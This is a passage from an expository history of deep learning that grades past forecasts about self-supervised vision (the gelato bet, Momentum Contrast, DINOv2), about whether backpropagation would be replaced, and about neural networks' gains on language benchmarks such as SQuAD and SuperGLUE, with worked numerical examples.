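Rescaling, a technique from *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues, 2015), changes the sizes of the weights in different layers so that fine-tuning works better, without changing what the network computes. For the two rescaled scores in the top row, the starting weights came from k-means, a simple way of grouping similar data that captures very little about objects. Krähenbühl and colleagues found that starting this way worked about as well as most unsupervised pre-training methods of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of those methods may therefore have come from starting weights of a suitable size rather than from anything the networks had learned about pictures.

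Efros lost the bet, since 46.3% is well short of 54.2%. The table also gives a partial answer to his question about the labels. In the first column, pre-training without labels brought 41% as much improvement as pre-training with labels: (46.3 − 40.7) / (54.2 − 40.7). The share was 50% with rescaling and 74% with the larger network. The extra pictures clearly helped even without labels, and they helped the larger network more.

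How badly he lost depends on which version of R-CNN he had to beat, which the terms did not specify. Within months of the deadline, a method without extra labels reached the 61.7% in the last column, higher than either of R-CNN's original scores. However, it used a 16-layer network, and Girshick and colleagues had already reached 66.0% with labels and a network of that depth. The fairest comparison is probably between networks of the same design, where methods with labels still scored about 5 to 7 points higher.

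The bet still seems to have helped the field. Efros counts four papers presented at a conference in late 2015 as the first on self-supervised learning for vision. He recalls that LeCun liked his talk and posted about it on Facebook.

### From jigsaws to Momentum Contrast

Four years later, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) cited the gelato bet in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and wrote that the hope of self-supervised learning outperforming supervised learning "remains unfulfilled". They thought researchers had put too much effort into inventing clever tasks and too little into using more data, although the main attraction of learning without labels was the unlimited supply of data.

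They took two existing tasks and made them bigger. One was to predict the colours of a photograph from a black-and-white copy. The other was a jigsaw puzzle, in which the network sees nine patches of a picture in a shuffled order and has to identify the order. Nine patches can be arranged in 362,880 ways, so the network chooses from a fixed list. When Goyal and colleagues lengthened the list from 100 orders to 10,000, a residual network with 50 layers gained 5 points on a test of object recognition, while the older and smaller AlexNet gained 1.9. Going from 1 million pictures to 100 million also helped the larger network more. (How much further size alone could take neural networks is the subject of a later section.)

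Their results were better than "unfulfilled" suggests. Their network matched one pre-trained on ImageNet labels at detecting objects in Pascal VOC 2007, the same kind of test as in the bet. It did better than that one at judging which way surfaces in a room face and at navigating buildings. It remained clearly behind at classifying pictures when Goyal and colleagues kept its features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top.

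In November of that year, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reported a stronger result with a different task. The team included Kaiming He, who had led the work on residual networks, and Ross Girshick, who had led the work on R-CNN.

Momentum Contrast makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, changing its colours and sometimes flipping it. One network turns the first copy into a vector q, and a second network turns the other copy into a vector k₊. The first network has to make q similar to k₊ and different from the vectors of thousands of other photographs. The error for one photograph is

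L = −log [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / τ) ]

The sum covers k₊ and all the other photographs' vectors, and τ is a constant that He and colleagues set to 0.07. The expression in the square brackets is the softmax from the section on attention. Here it gives the probability that the network would pick the right match.

Suppose there are only two other photographs. The similarity q · k is 0.50 for the right match and 0.43 and 0.36 for the others. Dividing by 0.07 widens the gap between successive values from 0.07 to 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the error is 0.41. If training raises the similarity of the right match to 0.64, its probability rises to 0.94 and the error drops to 0.07. To do this across a million photographs, the network has to find features that stay the same after cropping and recolouring, and what is in the picture is a good candidate.

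The comparison works best with many other photographs, more than fit into a computer's memory at once. He and colleagues therefore kept a queue of vectors from recent batches and reused them. But the network changes as it learns, so the older vectors would no longer be comparable with the new ones. To keep them comparable, they made the second network, which produces the queued vectors, change very slowly. After each step, its weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the first network's weights, an averaging that gives the method the "momentum" in its name.

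A network pre-trained this way beat its supervised counterpart on seven detection and segmentation (tracing the outline of each object) tasks, including on Pascal VOC, and in some cases by a large margin. Efros had bet on this result, and it came in a fair comparison just over four years after his deadline, so he was right about the direction but wrong about the date. The bet allowed any method that used no extra labels, so his forecast can't be graded on a more specific mechanism.

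Momentum Contrast's success at detection is less impressive than it sounds. Detection had become a weaker test of pre-training, because a network that starts from random weights can catch up with a pre-trained one if it has enough detection examples and trains for longer. Momentum Contrast was also still well behind networks trained on labels at naming objects. With its features fixed and a simple classifier on top, it got about 61% of ImageNet pictures right on the first guess, whereas the 34-layer residual network of 2015, trained on the labels, got 75%.

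### Text got there first

Kaiming He and colleagues began their paper by noting that unsupervised learning was already highly successful in language, while supervised pre-training still dominated vision. As examples of the success in language, they cited two transformers from 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT.

GPT learned to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. After reading "The gelato melted in the", the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the next word is "sun" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. The network predicts each word from the words before it, so a book of 100,000 words supplies about 100,000 training examples without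 anyone labelling it.

BERT was trained mainly to fill in missing words. Google's researchers selected about 15% of the words in a text, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "She paid the ___ into her account", the words after the gap are more helpful than the ones before it. Using the words on both sides makes BERT good at analysing existing text. GPT predicts each word from only the words before it, which lets it write text one word at a time.

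OpenAI and Google then fine-tuned their networks with labels, for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Girshick and colleagues had also pre-trained and then fine-tuned R-CNN, but their pre-training needed labels too.

Doersch and colleagues wrote in 2015 that predicting pixels is much harder than predicting words, because the same object can produce a huge variety of pixels. A language model can give a probability to every token on a list of tens of thousands. A 16-by-16-pixel patch of a colour photograph consists of 768 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no list could hold every possible patch. Most of the differences between patches, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, have nothing to do with what the picture shows.

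The review correctly forecast that unsupervised learning would become far more important. Self-supervised pre-training became the first stage in building practically every large language model, now the best-known products of deep learning. The forecast is too vague to grade on mechanism, because it named no method, or on timing, because "in the longer term" could mean 2018 or 2040. The argument behind it fits the outcome less well. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were thinking of learning by observing the world, but the first great success came from learning from text, which people can do only after they have learned a great deal in other ways.

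### Were the favoured methods the ones that worked?

Many of the researchers who believed in unsupervised learning in 2015 were working on generative models that treat a photograph as the product of a few hidden factors, such as the object, its pose and the lighting. These models learn to infer the factors from a picture and to produce pictures from the factors. In principle this is an excellent way to learn a representation, because the factors are the representation. Doersch and colleagues explained that it had not worked yet because computing the factors behind a given picture exactly is not feasible, even for fairly simple models, so researchers had to approximate. The results were promising on small pictures such as handwritten digits, but no model of this kind had proved effective on high-resolution photographs.

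GPT is generative in a different way. It gives a probability to any text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ by multiplying its predictions for one word at a time:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. A model that uses this formula needs no hidden causes, so it avoids the difficult step of inferring them. Researchers had known the formula for decades, and the RNNs of 2015 already used it to predict words. People who expected generative models in general to succeed were therefore right about text, but the particular models that attracted most of the hope did not lead to that success.

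In vision, the first methods to match training with labels were not generative. A network trained to predict patch positions or with Momentum Contrast cannot produce a picture. Doersch and colleagues had suspected that training networks to reconstruct pictures would make them learn unimportant details such as random textures, and for several years the results seemed to support this.

In 2021 the masked autoencoder brought reconstruction back. It hides most of the patches in a picture and trains a transformer to fill in the missing pixels, much as BERT fills in missing words. In a 2023 talk Efros called it the current winner, but said it did not seem to improve much with scale. He and his colleagues had moved on to copying GPT more directly. They converted 1.68 billion images into 420 billion tokens and trained a model to predict the next token, which let them give it a new task by showing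 it a few examples. Their data included pictures that people had annotated, so this was not a pure test of learning without labels.

### Vision in 2025 and 2026

The strongest label-free features in vision came from another approach. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) reviews DINOv2, a system from Meta that trains two networks together. The "student" receives both large and small crops of a picture, the "teacher" receives only large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. Since a small crop might show only a dog's paw, the student has to learn what usually goes with a paw. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, as in Momentum Contrast. Because the method doesn't compare different photographs, the designers add adjustments that stop the two networks from giving every picture the same output.

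According to Scardecchia, DINOv2 beat OpenCLIP and similar systems on most benchmarks. OpenCLIP learns to match pictures from the web with their captions. Researchers call this weak supervision because people wrote the captions, but not to train a network. Beating OpenCLIP is a harder test than the gelato bet's, because web captions are far more plentiful than ImageNet labels and describe far more than 1,000 categories.

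James Hays, who teaches computer vision at Georgia Tech, was more cautious in a spring 2026 lecture, *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning*. He told his students that self-supervised methods are "pretty close" to matching supervised ones, but that getting there takes longer training, bigger models and careful tuning. He called the gelato bet "just a bit premature", which seems about right for vision. Learning without labels went from clearly worse than supervised learning to roughly equal, and better on some tasks, but it did not become much better overall, as it had in language.

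### The human part that remained

People still contribute a good deal to training that uses no labels. Efros pointed out in 2023 that choosing how to alter the pictures is itself a form of supervision. A designer who changes the colours at random trains the network to ignore colour. This helps it recognise cars, which come in many colours, but makes it worse at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

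The choice of pictures also matters. ImageNet's photographs usually show one object in the middle, because people collected them to illustrate categories. Goyal and colleagues found that, for recognising objects, 14 million ImageNet pictures without their labels worked as well as 100 million random ones from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For recognising scenes such as kitchens and beaches, 1 million Flickr pictures worked as well as the 14 million from ImageNet. A system trained on ImageNet without labels therefore still benefits from the work people did to select the pictures.

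Language models still learn from human judgement at the end of training. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, companies have people write examples of good answers and then compare pairs of the model's answers. A second network learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), where a and b are the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write answers with high scores.

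This stage uses a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training but has a large effect. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model had also been pre-trained, so the result does not show that feedback could replace pre-training. The slogan in the title of Efros's talk, that the revolution will not be supervised, was only partly right about how models would learn. They learned mostly without labels, but companies needed human judgements to make them useful as assistants.

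## Backpropagation: would it have to be replaced?

Almost every network described so far learned by backpropagation, whether it was trained on labels, missing words or rewards. Many researchers doubted that this could last. Some had long thought backpropagation would get stuck in poor solutions, and neuroscientists objected that the brain cannot learn this way. A few people concluded that AI would need a different learning procedure, and in 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to popularize backpropagation, seemed to agree with them. These three claims need separate grades, because whether the first two are true doesn't settle whether AI needs a different learning procedure.

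### Would training get stuck?

Hinton described how researchers saw backpropagation in the 1990s to Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews. Other methods did better on the small data sets of the time and needed less fiddling. One of them, the support vector machine, beat backpropagation even at its showcase task, reading handwritten digits. Most researchers decided it was hopeless to expect a network to learn many layers of features from only inputs and correct answers.

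Local minima were the theoretical basis for this pessimism. Training stops where every derivative of the error is zero, but such a point is a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction from it. If the error rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass.

Suppose, as a crude approximation, that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With two weights, a quarter of the points with zero derivatives would be minima. With 20 weights, the share would be about one in a million, and the image networks of 2015 had tens of millions of weights. Real directions are not independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that the share of downward directions shrinks as the error falls. The points that can trap a network therefore tend to have a low error already.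 LeCun and colleagues relied on this work in their *Nature* review, along with an analysis by Anna Choromanska and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion.

Saddles can still slow training down. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might have the error E = 1 + u² − v² near a saddle at u = v = 0. If training starts at u = 1 and v = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies u by 0.8 and v by 1.2. The error falls from 2 to 1.03 in the first eight updates, but only to 0.99 in the next six. Someone watching might conclude that training had reached a minimum, but after ten more updates the error is 0.37.

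The theory relied on simplifying assumptions that real networks violate, so the practical evidence was more convincing. LeCun and colleagues reported that large networks nearly always reached solutions of similar quality, whatever weights they started from. The old forecast that backpropagation would fail on deep networks was wrong. Very deep networks were hard to train for other reasons, but the shortcut connections in residual networks solved that problem without replacing backpropagation.

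### What a brain would need

In the two-weight example at the start, the derivative for the hidden unit was ∂E/∂h = ∂E/∂y × w₂. The weight w₂ is the strength of the connection from h to y, and backpropagation uses it a second time to carry the error from y back to h. In a brain, signals normally cross a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in only one direction. A brain that used backpropagation would need a second connection, from y to h. It would also have to keep the two connections equally strong as learning changed them, a difficulty called the weight transport problem.

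Timing is another difficulty, because the backward pass needs the results of the forward pass, so all the neurons would have to switch between the two phases together. *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) lists six objections, including these two, but none of them is a problem for backpropagation on a computer.

| What backpropagation needs | The difficulty for a brain | What a computer does |
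|---|---|---|
| A backward pass that only multiplies and adds | Neurons mix such steps with non-linear ones | Runs different arithmetic in each direction |
| The exact slope of each unit's function | A feedback path would have to know the state of the forward path | Stores the state in memory |
| The same weights in both directions | Forward and backward connections are separate | Reads the same stored number twice |
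| Continuous values | Neurons send spikes, which are all or nothing | Stores numbers with decimal places |
| Separate, timed phases | Nothing obvious keeps the phases in step | Finishes one pass, then starts the other |
| A target for the output | It is unclear where the target would come from | Uses a label or the next word |

Bengio and colleagues tried to design a procedure that a brain could carry out. They started from a pattern that neuroscientists had measured in real synapses. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, the connection gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the connection gets weaker. They suggested that this follows from a simple rule:

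change in weight ∝ S × dV/dt

Here S marks a spike from the sending neuron, and dV/dt is how fast the receiving neuron's voltage is rising at that moment. A neuron with a rising voltage will probably fire soon, and one with a falling voltage has probably just fired, so the rule reproduces the timing effect. In a simulation, it matched the effect closely. The rule also reduces the error if something pushes each neuron's voltage towards a better value.

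To supply that push, Bengio and colleagues used target propagation, which gives each layer a target for its activity instead of a derivative. Suppose a unit with activity h = 1 has to predict the activity x of a unit below it. Its prediction is g(h) = 2h, or 2, but x is really 3. A separate set of upward connections has learned to undo g, so f(x) = x/2. The procedure sends both the true and the predicted activity up through f and takes the difference:

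Δh = f(x) − f(g(h)) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

The full formula also divides by the variance of the unit's noise, which is 1 here. Raising h to 1.5 makes the prediction exactly 3. The procedure never calculates a derivative or uses g's weights in reverse.

Bengio and colleagues tested the whole scheme by training a network with two hidden layers to produce handwritten digits. They scored it by estimating how much probability it assigned to real digits, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. The network scored 236, compared with 225 for a generative adversarial network, a leading method of the time. But the same trained network scored only 126 when they sampled digits from it more directly, so much of the result came from the sampling method. They called the work exploratory and said it met every objection except the one about timed phases.

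They also thought that using targets instead might help machines learn. Backpropagation learns little where derivatives are close to zero, as they are for units that can only be on or off, and targets might work better there. But they wrote only that leaving backpropagation "could be useful", which is too vague to grade.

### Feedback through the wrong weights

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found a much simpler way around weight transport, which they released in 2014 and published in a journal in 2016. Their method, which they called feedback alignment, sent the error back through fixed random weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones and the network learned, even though random weights would be expected to send useless corrections to the earlier layers.

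The two-weight network can show the effect, again with input x = 2, target t = 3 and starting weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. For simplicity, the hidden unit now passes on its sum without a ReLU, and the step size is 0.05. The error travels back from y to h through a fixed weight of −1, which has the wrong sign.

| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
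| 3 | −0.22 | 1.19 | −0.52 | 6.19 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.87 | −1.73 | 11.20 |
| 7 | −1.89 | −0.22 | 0.82 | 2.38 |
| 9 | −2.14 | −0.70 | 3.01 | 0.00 |

At first the incorrect feedback lowers w₁ when it should raise it, and the error grows. But w₂ is next to the output and needs no feedback, so it always moves in the right direction for the current value of h. Once w₁ has made h negative, w₂ falls until it is negative too. It then has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback is correct from then on.

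This weakened the argument that the brain cannot use anything like backpropagation, because exact copies of the weights turned out to be unnecessary, at least in small networks. It did not answer the other five objections. Neuroscientists still don't know whether the brain uses some approximation of backpropagation, but the narrower claim that it cannot run the textbook procedure has held up well.

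### "Throw it all away and start again"

At a Toronto conference in September 2017, Hinton told the news site Axios that his view of the existing approach was "throw it all away and start again", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Axios added that he thought major progress would probably require entirely new methods. Hinton said the future depended on a graduate student who was "deeply suspicious of everything I have said". Other scientists at the conference disagreed and expected backpropagation to remain central.

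The remark spread widely. A month later WPI, a university in Massachusetts, reported it as a call for the industry to start over and asked its researchers to respond. Similar doubts were appearing elsewhere. The same September, MIT Technology Review (2017) said that almost every recent advance in AI depended on a breakthrough three decades old, and that progress would slow unless the field confronted serious limitations.

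Hinton later told Ford that the context of his remark "wasn't properly reported". He said he had been talking about understanding the brain. If the brain does not use backpropagation, he said, whatever it uses instead would be interesting to try in machines, but it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation.

This explanation does not fit easily with Axios's paraphrase, which was about progress in AI, but it is consistent with another interview. In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton told Jennifer Robinson that faster computers and bigger data sets were sure to bring more rapid progress, though he suspected the existing types of neural network "are not the best". He probably believed that the current methods would keep improving and that better ones could be found.

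He gave no date, and the grade depends on what he meant. If he was forecasting that major progress would require a replacement for backpropagation, he was wrong about the mechanism, since the progress of the next nine years came without one. A suggestion that the brain's method would be worth trying is too vague to grade, because a failed trial would not contradict it.

### How the alternatives fared

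As far as is publicly known, backpropagation trains every leading language model of 2026. It calculates the derivatives for predicting the next token in pre-training and for imitating good answers in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs it too. In the rule that Mnih and colleagues used for glimpses, backpropagation supplies the term ∂ log p / ∂w, and the reward only determines the size and sign of the step along it. Engineers have changed other parts of training, including how they convert derivatives into steps and how they divide the work among thousands of chips, but they still calculate the derivatives with the chain rule.

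*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, tested versions of target propagation and feedback alignment, the main alternatives to backpropagation in 2015. Many did well on handwritten digits, but on ImageNet they were far worse than backpropagation. One likely reason is that an approximate error signal becomes less accurate with each layer it passes through. A later method let the backward weights learn to match the forward ones and came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. It did so by solving the weight transport problem, which meant the network was again using something very similar to backpropagation.

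Hinton continued to look for a replacement. In December 2022 he presented the forward-forward algorithm to an audience of thousands at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass:

1. The network receives a real example, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7" attached. Each layer changes its own weights to raise its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities.
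2. The network receives a false example, such as the same picture labelled "4". Each layer changes its weights to lower its goodness.
3. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

A layer with activities 1 and 2 has a goodness of 1² + 2² = 5. If the threshold is 3, the layer gives the example a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(5 − 3))), or 88%, of being real. With activities of 1 and 1, the goodness is 2 and the probability falls to 27%. Each layer can adjust its weights using only information inside the layer, so the network doesn't have to send errors back from the output. A layer scales its activities to a standard length before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could simply reuse the previous layer's goodness to classify the example.

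Aaron Brindle of Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which Hinton has a stake, asked him whether the algorithm brought him closer to understanding the brain. Hinton answered, "That's the hope", and added that he might be the only person who thought so. His experiments used small pictures, and the algorithm was slower and somewhat less accurate than backpropagation. He did not expect it to replace backpropagation where electricity was plentiful.

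The most practical recent alternative to backpropagation is a version of one of the oldest, which is to change a weight slightly and see whether the network improves. Hinton told Ford that backpropagation is a billion times faster than doing this one weight at a time in a network with a billion weights. Newer versions change all the weights at once, in a random direction, and use the resulting change in error to decide how far to move them.

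In the two-weight example, the true derivatives are −4 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. If both weights rise together, the error falls at a rate of 6, and the method estimates both derivatives as −6. If w₁ rises and w₂ falls, the error falls at a rate of 2, and the estimates are −2 and +2. The estimates from the two trials average to the true derivatives, but each trial alone gives poor estimates. With a billion weights, the inaccuracies take an enormous number of trials to cancel out.

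Methods that use only forward passes need less memory than backpropagation, because they can discard each layer's activities immediately instead of storing them until a backward pass reaches them. In 2023 researchers at Princeton used this approach to fine-tune a language model with 30 billion weights on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. With backpropagation, the same chip could handle only about 2.7 billion weights. In 2025 several groups fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, a related method that tries out many random changes in parallel. But all of these researchers started with models that had been pre-trained with backpropagation, and fine-tuning is much easier than pre-training because a good model usually needs only a small adjustment. No laboratory has publicly reported training a leading language model from scratch without backpropagation.

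### Why the brain was a poor guide

Five of the six objections in the table concern what neurons can send, store and coordinate. They show that backpropagation would be difficult to build out of neurons, but they are not evidence that it learns badly when a computer runs it. Even if the brain, the best learning system anyone knows of, does not use backpropagation, the procedure it uses instead may not learn better, because evolution had to find one that works with living cells.

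Hinton had already wrongly dismissed backpropagation once. He told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that in the 1980s he withdrew as an author of a book on neural networks because its main subject was backpropagation, which he considered "a silly idea". He thought the future was Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off at random and which learn by comparing their activity with and without data. When he compared the two methods in 1984, backpropagation worked much better. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues still considered Boltzmann machines probably the most biologically plausible method for deep networks.

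By 2023 Hinton had reversed the argument. He told CBS News that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more. This suggested to him that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that changing his mind was part of why he left Google. He also pointed out that copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns. They can do this because they have identical weights and can pool their derivatives, whereas no two brains have the same connections.

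The comparison doesn't prove that backpropagation is the better learning rule, because brains and chatbots may solve different problems. A chatbot reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, while much of a brain deals with seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, or one second for every 40,000 connections in the brain. Meta trained a model with 405 billion weights on over 15 trillion tokens, or at least 37 tokens for every weight. A rule that packs a great deal of data into relatively few connections suits the model, but it may not be the best rule for a brain.

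### What could still replace it

The best argument that backpropagation will be replaced is its own history. In the early 1990s most researchers gave up on it because it lost to other methods on small problems. That proved to be a mistake as computers and data sets grew. Today's alternatives have had far less money and engineering behind them, and even the ImageNet tests of 2018 were small by 2026 standards. Chips and software have also developed around backpropagation, which makes any competitor look slow.

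However, the alternatives to backpropagation have so far become less competitive as problems got larger. Target propagation and feedback alignment roughly matched it on digits but did worse on photographs, whereas backpropagation itself had looked mediocre on small problems and then outperformed other methods on large ones. A new method would have to do well on large problems before a company risked an expensive training run on it.

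Analogue chips could change this. They calculate with electrical currents instead of stored digits and could use much less energy, but no two behave exactly alike. Backpropagation needs an accurate description of the forward pass, which nobody has for such a chip. Forward-forward doesn't need one, and Hinton designed it partly for this kind of hardware. If training without backpropagation becomes common, it will probably start on devices with little power or memory, or in fine-tuning, where methods that use only forward passes already work. Replacing backpropagation in the pre-training of the largest models would require a method that improves relative to it as networks grow, and no method tried on a large scale has done that.

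## Language: would deep learning transform it?

By 2015, networks trained with backpropagation had overtaken older methods on images and speech. Their results on text were weaker, and researchers disagreed about whether that would change. Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science at Stanford, collected several of their opinions and added his own in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). The essay came from his presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for natural language processing (NLP). NLP researchers build systems to analyse, translate and write text.

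Manning had reasons to sympathise with both sides. He had taken up neural networks early, when using them for language met "fierce resistance", as his colleague Percy Liang told Stanford University (2024). But many people in his audience had built their careers on older methods, and he told them "Don't panic".

### Flattened, or left alone?

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, gave the boldest opinion at a workshop in July 2015, when he said NLP was like "a rabbit in the headlights of the Deep Learning machine" and was about to be flattened. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that natural language understanding was deep learning's "next big step" and that machines would come to understand whole sentences and paragraphs. Manning dates LeCun's statement to June 2015, but the article he cites is from December 2014. Hinton made a five-year forecast about text and video, which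 the next section covers.

Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, was more sceptical. In September 2014 he wrote on Reddit that if he had a billion dollars, he would spend it on natural language processing. But he found deep learning's results on language less convincing than its results on vision, and he doubted that the way forward was "to couple huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures".

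Manning agreed with Jordan about the results. Google had just reported 49% fewer errors in its voicemail transcripts, but deep learning had not produced "sudden 25% or 50% error reductions" in the harder language tasks. Manning thought that could easily remain true, because dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing, such as turning sound into words. He was much less convinced by Jordan's doubt about data and black boxes, but he did expect the problems of language itself to remain central, along with the linguists who design systems to deal with them.

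Manning's view is unusually easy to check because he gave percentages. If a score out of 100 rises from a to b, the error falls by (b − a) / (100 − a). A rise from 80 to 85 therefore cuts the error by 25%, while a rise from 40 to 45 cuts it by about 8%.

### Translation

Google's neural translation system came out nine months after the essay. It used eight-layer LSTMs, with attention between the two languages. For the main comparison, Google took 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites, and had people fluent in both languages rate the translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

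| Languages | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translators | Google's error reduction | Reduction measured from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
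| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* claims that the new system cut errors by about 60%, but that figure measures how much of the gap between the old system and human translators it closed. From English to French, for example, the gap was 0.56 points and the neural system gained 0.36. Manning's example counted errors against a perfect transcript, so it is fairer to compare the translations with a perfect score of 6, as in the last column. On that measure, the reductions range from just under 25% to 49%.

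These percentages are only approximate because they are based on ratings, not counts of errors. The sentences were also short and isolated, and Google left longer texts and especially difficult cases for later work. Still, the ratings are probably better evidence than BLEU scores. When Google used reinforcement learning to raise the system's BLEU score by 0.8 on a public test, human raters liked the translations no better.

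Less than a year after Manning's essay, there were already gains of the size he had in mind in translation, a language task that is not signal processing.

### Answering questions about a passage

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced a test of reading comprehension with 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a run of words in the passage. The score, F1, combines the share of the system's words that are correct (precision, P) with the share of the correct words that it found (recall, R):

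F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One passage describes precipitation as falling under gravity, and the question is what causes it to fall. If the right answer is "gravity" and a system answers "under gravity", the answer's precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

Rajpurkar and colleagues built a system of the older kind, which chose among candidate answers using 180 million features. Many of them described the grammatical links between words in the question and in the passage. The system scored 51.0, compared with 86.8 for people. Within four months a neural network reached 70.3, a 39% reduction in error. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues) reported 93.2, above even the 91.2 that the test's leaderboard gives for people.

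These scores exaggerate how well the systems could read. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage, without changing the right answer, and the average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36. A second edition of SQuAD included questions that the passage does not answer, and BERT scored only 83.1 on it. This was 5.1 points better than the previous best system, a 23% reduction in error, which narrowly missed Manning's lower threshold.

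### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A system could do well on SQuAD and be useless for other tasks, so Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine tasks into one score in *GLUE*. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether a film review is favourable. Several test whether one sentence follows from another. The best system they tried scored 70.0, and they wrote that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

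That was true in April 2018, but by July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 they had measured for people without special training. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues replaced most of the tasks with harder ones. They estimated human performance at 89.8, and their best version of BERT scored 71.5. They expected the gap to be hard to close, but it closed in about 20 months. A larger transformer, described in *DeBERTa* (2020), reached 89.9 in late December 2020, and a combination of several such models reached 90.3 a week later.

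| Test | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Hand-designed features, 51.0 | First neural systems, 70.3 | 39% |
| SQuAD | First neural systems, 70.3 | BERT, 93.2 | 77% |
| GLUE | Pre-trained word vectors only, 63.7 | GPT, 72.8 | 25% |
| GLUE | GPT, 72.8 | BERT, 80.5 | 28% |
| GLUE | BERT, 80.5 | Best of July 2019, 88.4 | 41% |
| SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training, 71.5 | DeBERTa, 90.3 | 66% |

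One SuperGLUE task consists of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun is hard to interpret without everyday knowledge. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too narrow", "it" is the door, but if "narrow" becomes "wide", "it" is the piano. In 2019 BERT got 64.3% of these right, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, and DeBERTa later got 95.9%.

DeBERTa's lead over people depended on one task and on how the scores were averaged. It beat them on only three of the eight tasks. Most of its advantage came from one of those three, in which each question has several right answers and the human score was unusually low. Without that task, people would lead by 93.1 to 92.3. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 100 and 64 have an ordinary average of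 82 but a geometric mean of 80. On this measure, people led by 88.7 to 87.6.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of examples meant to show their weaknesses. In one, a model had to recognize that "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply that the speaker has never seen a hummingbird. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, people scored 80, and the best models in 2019 scored 42. Some models did worse than chance on certain kinds of logic.

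Whether or not DeBERTa had reached human level, it made about a third as many errors as the best system of 19 months earlier, so dramatic gains were not confined to signal processing. Manning wrote only that the gains "may" have been limited in this way, so his forecast is strictly too vague to grade. But he evidently thought such a limit quite likely, and that turned out to be wrong. LeCun was right about the direction, though "next" is too vague to grade as a date.

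### Linguistic knowledge or more data

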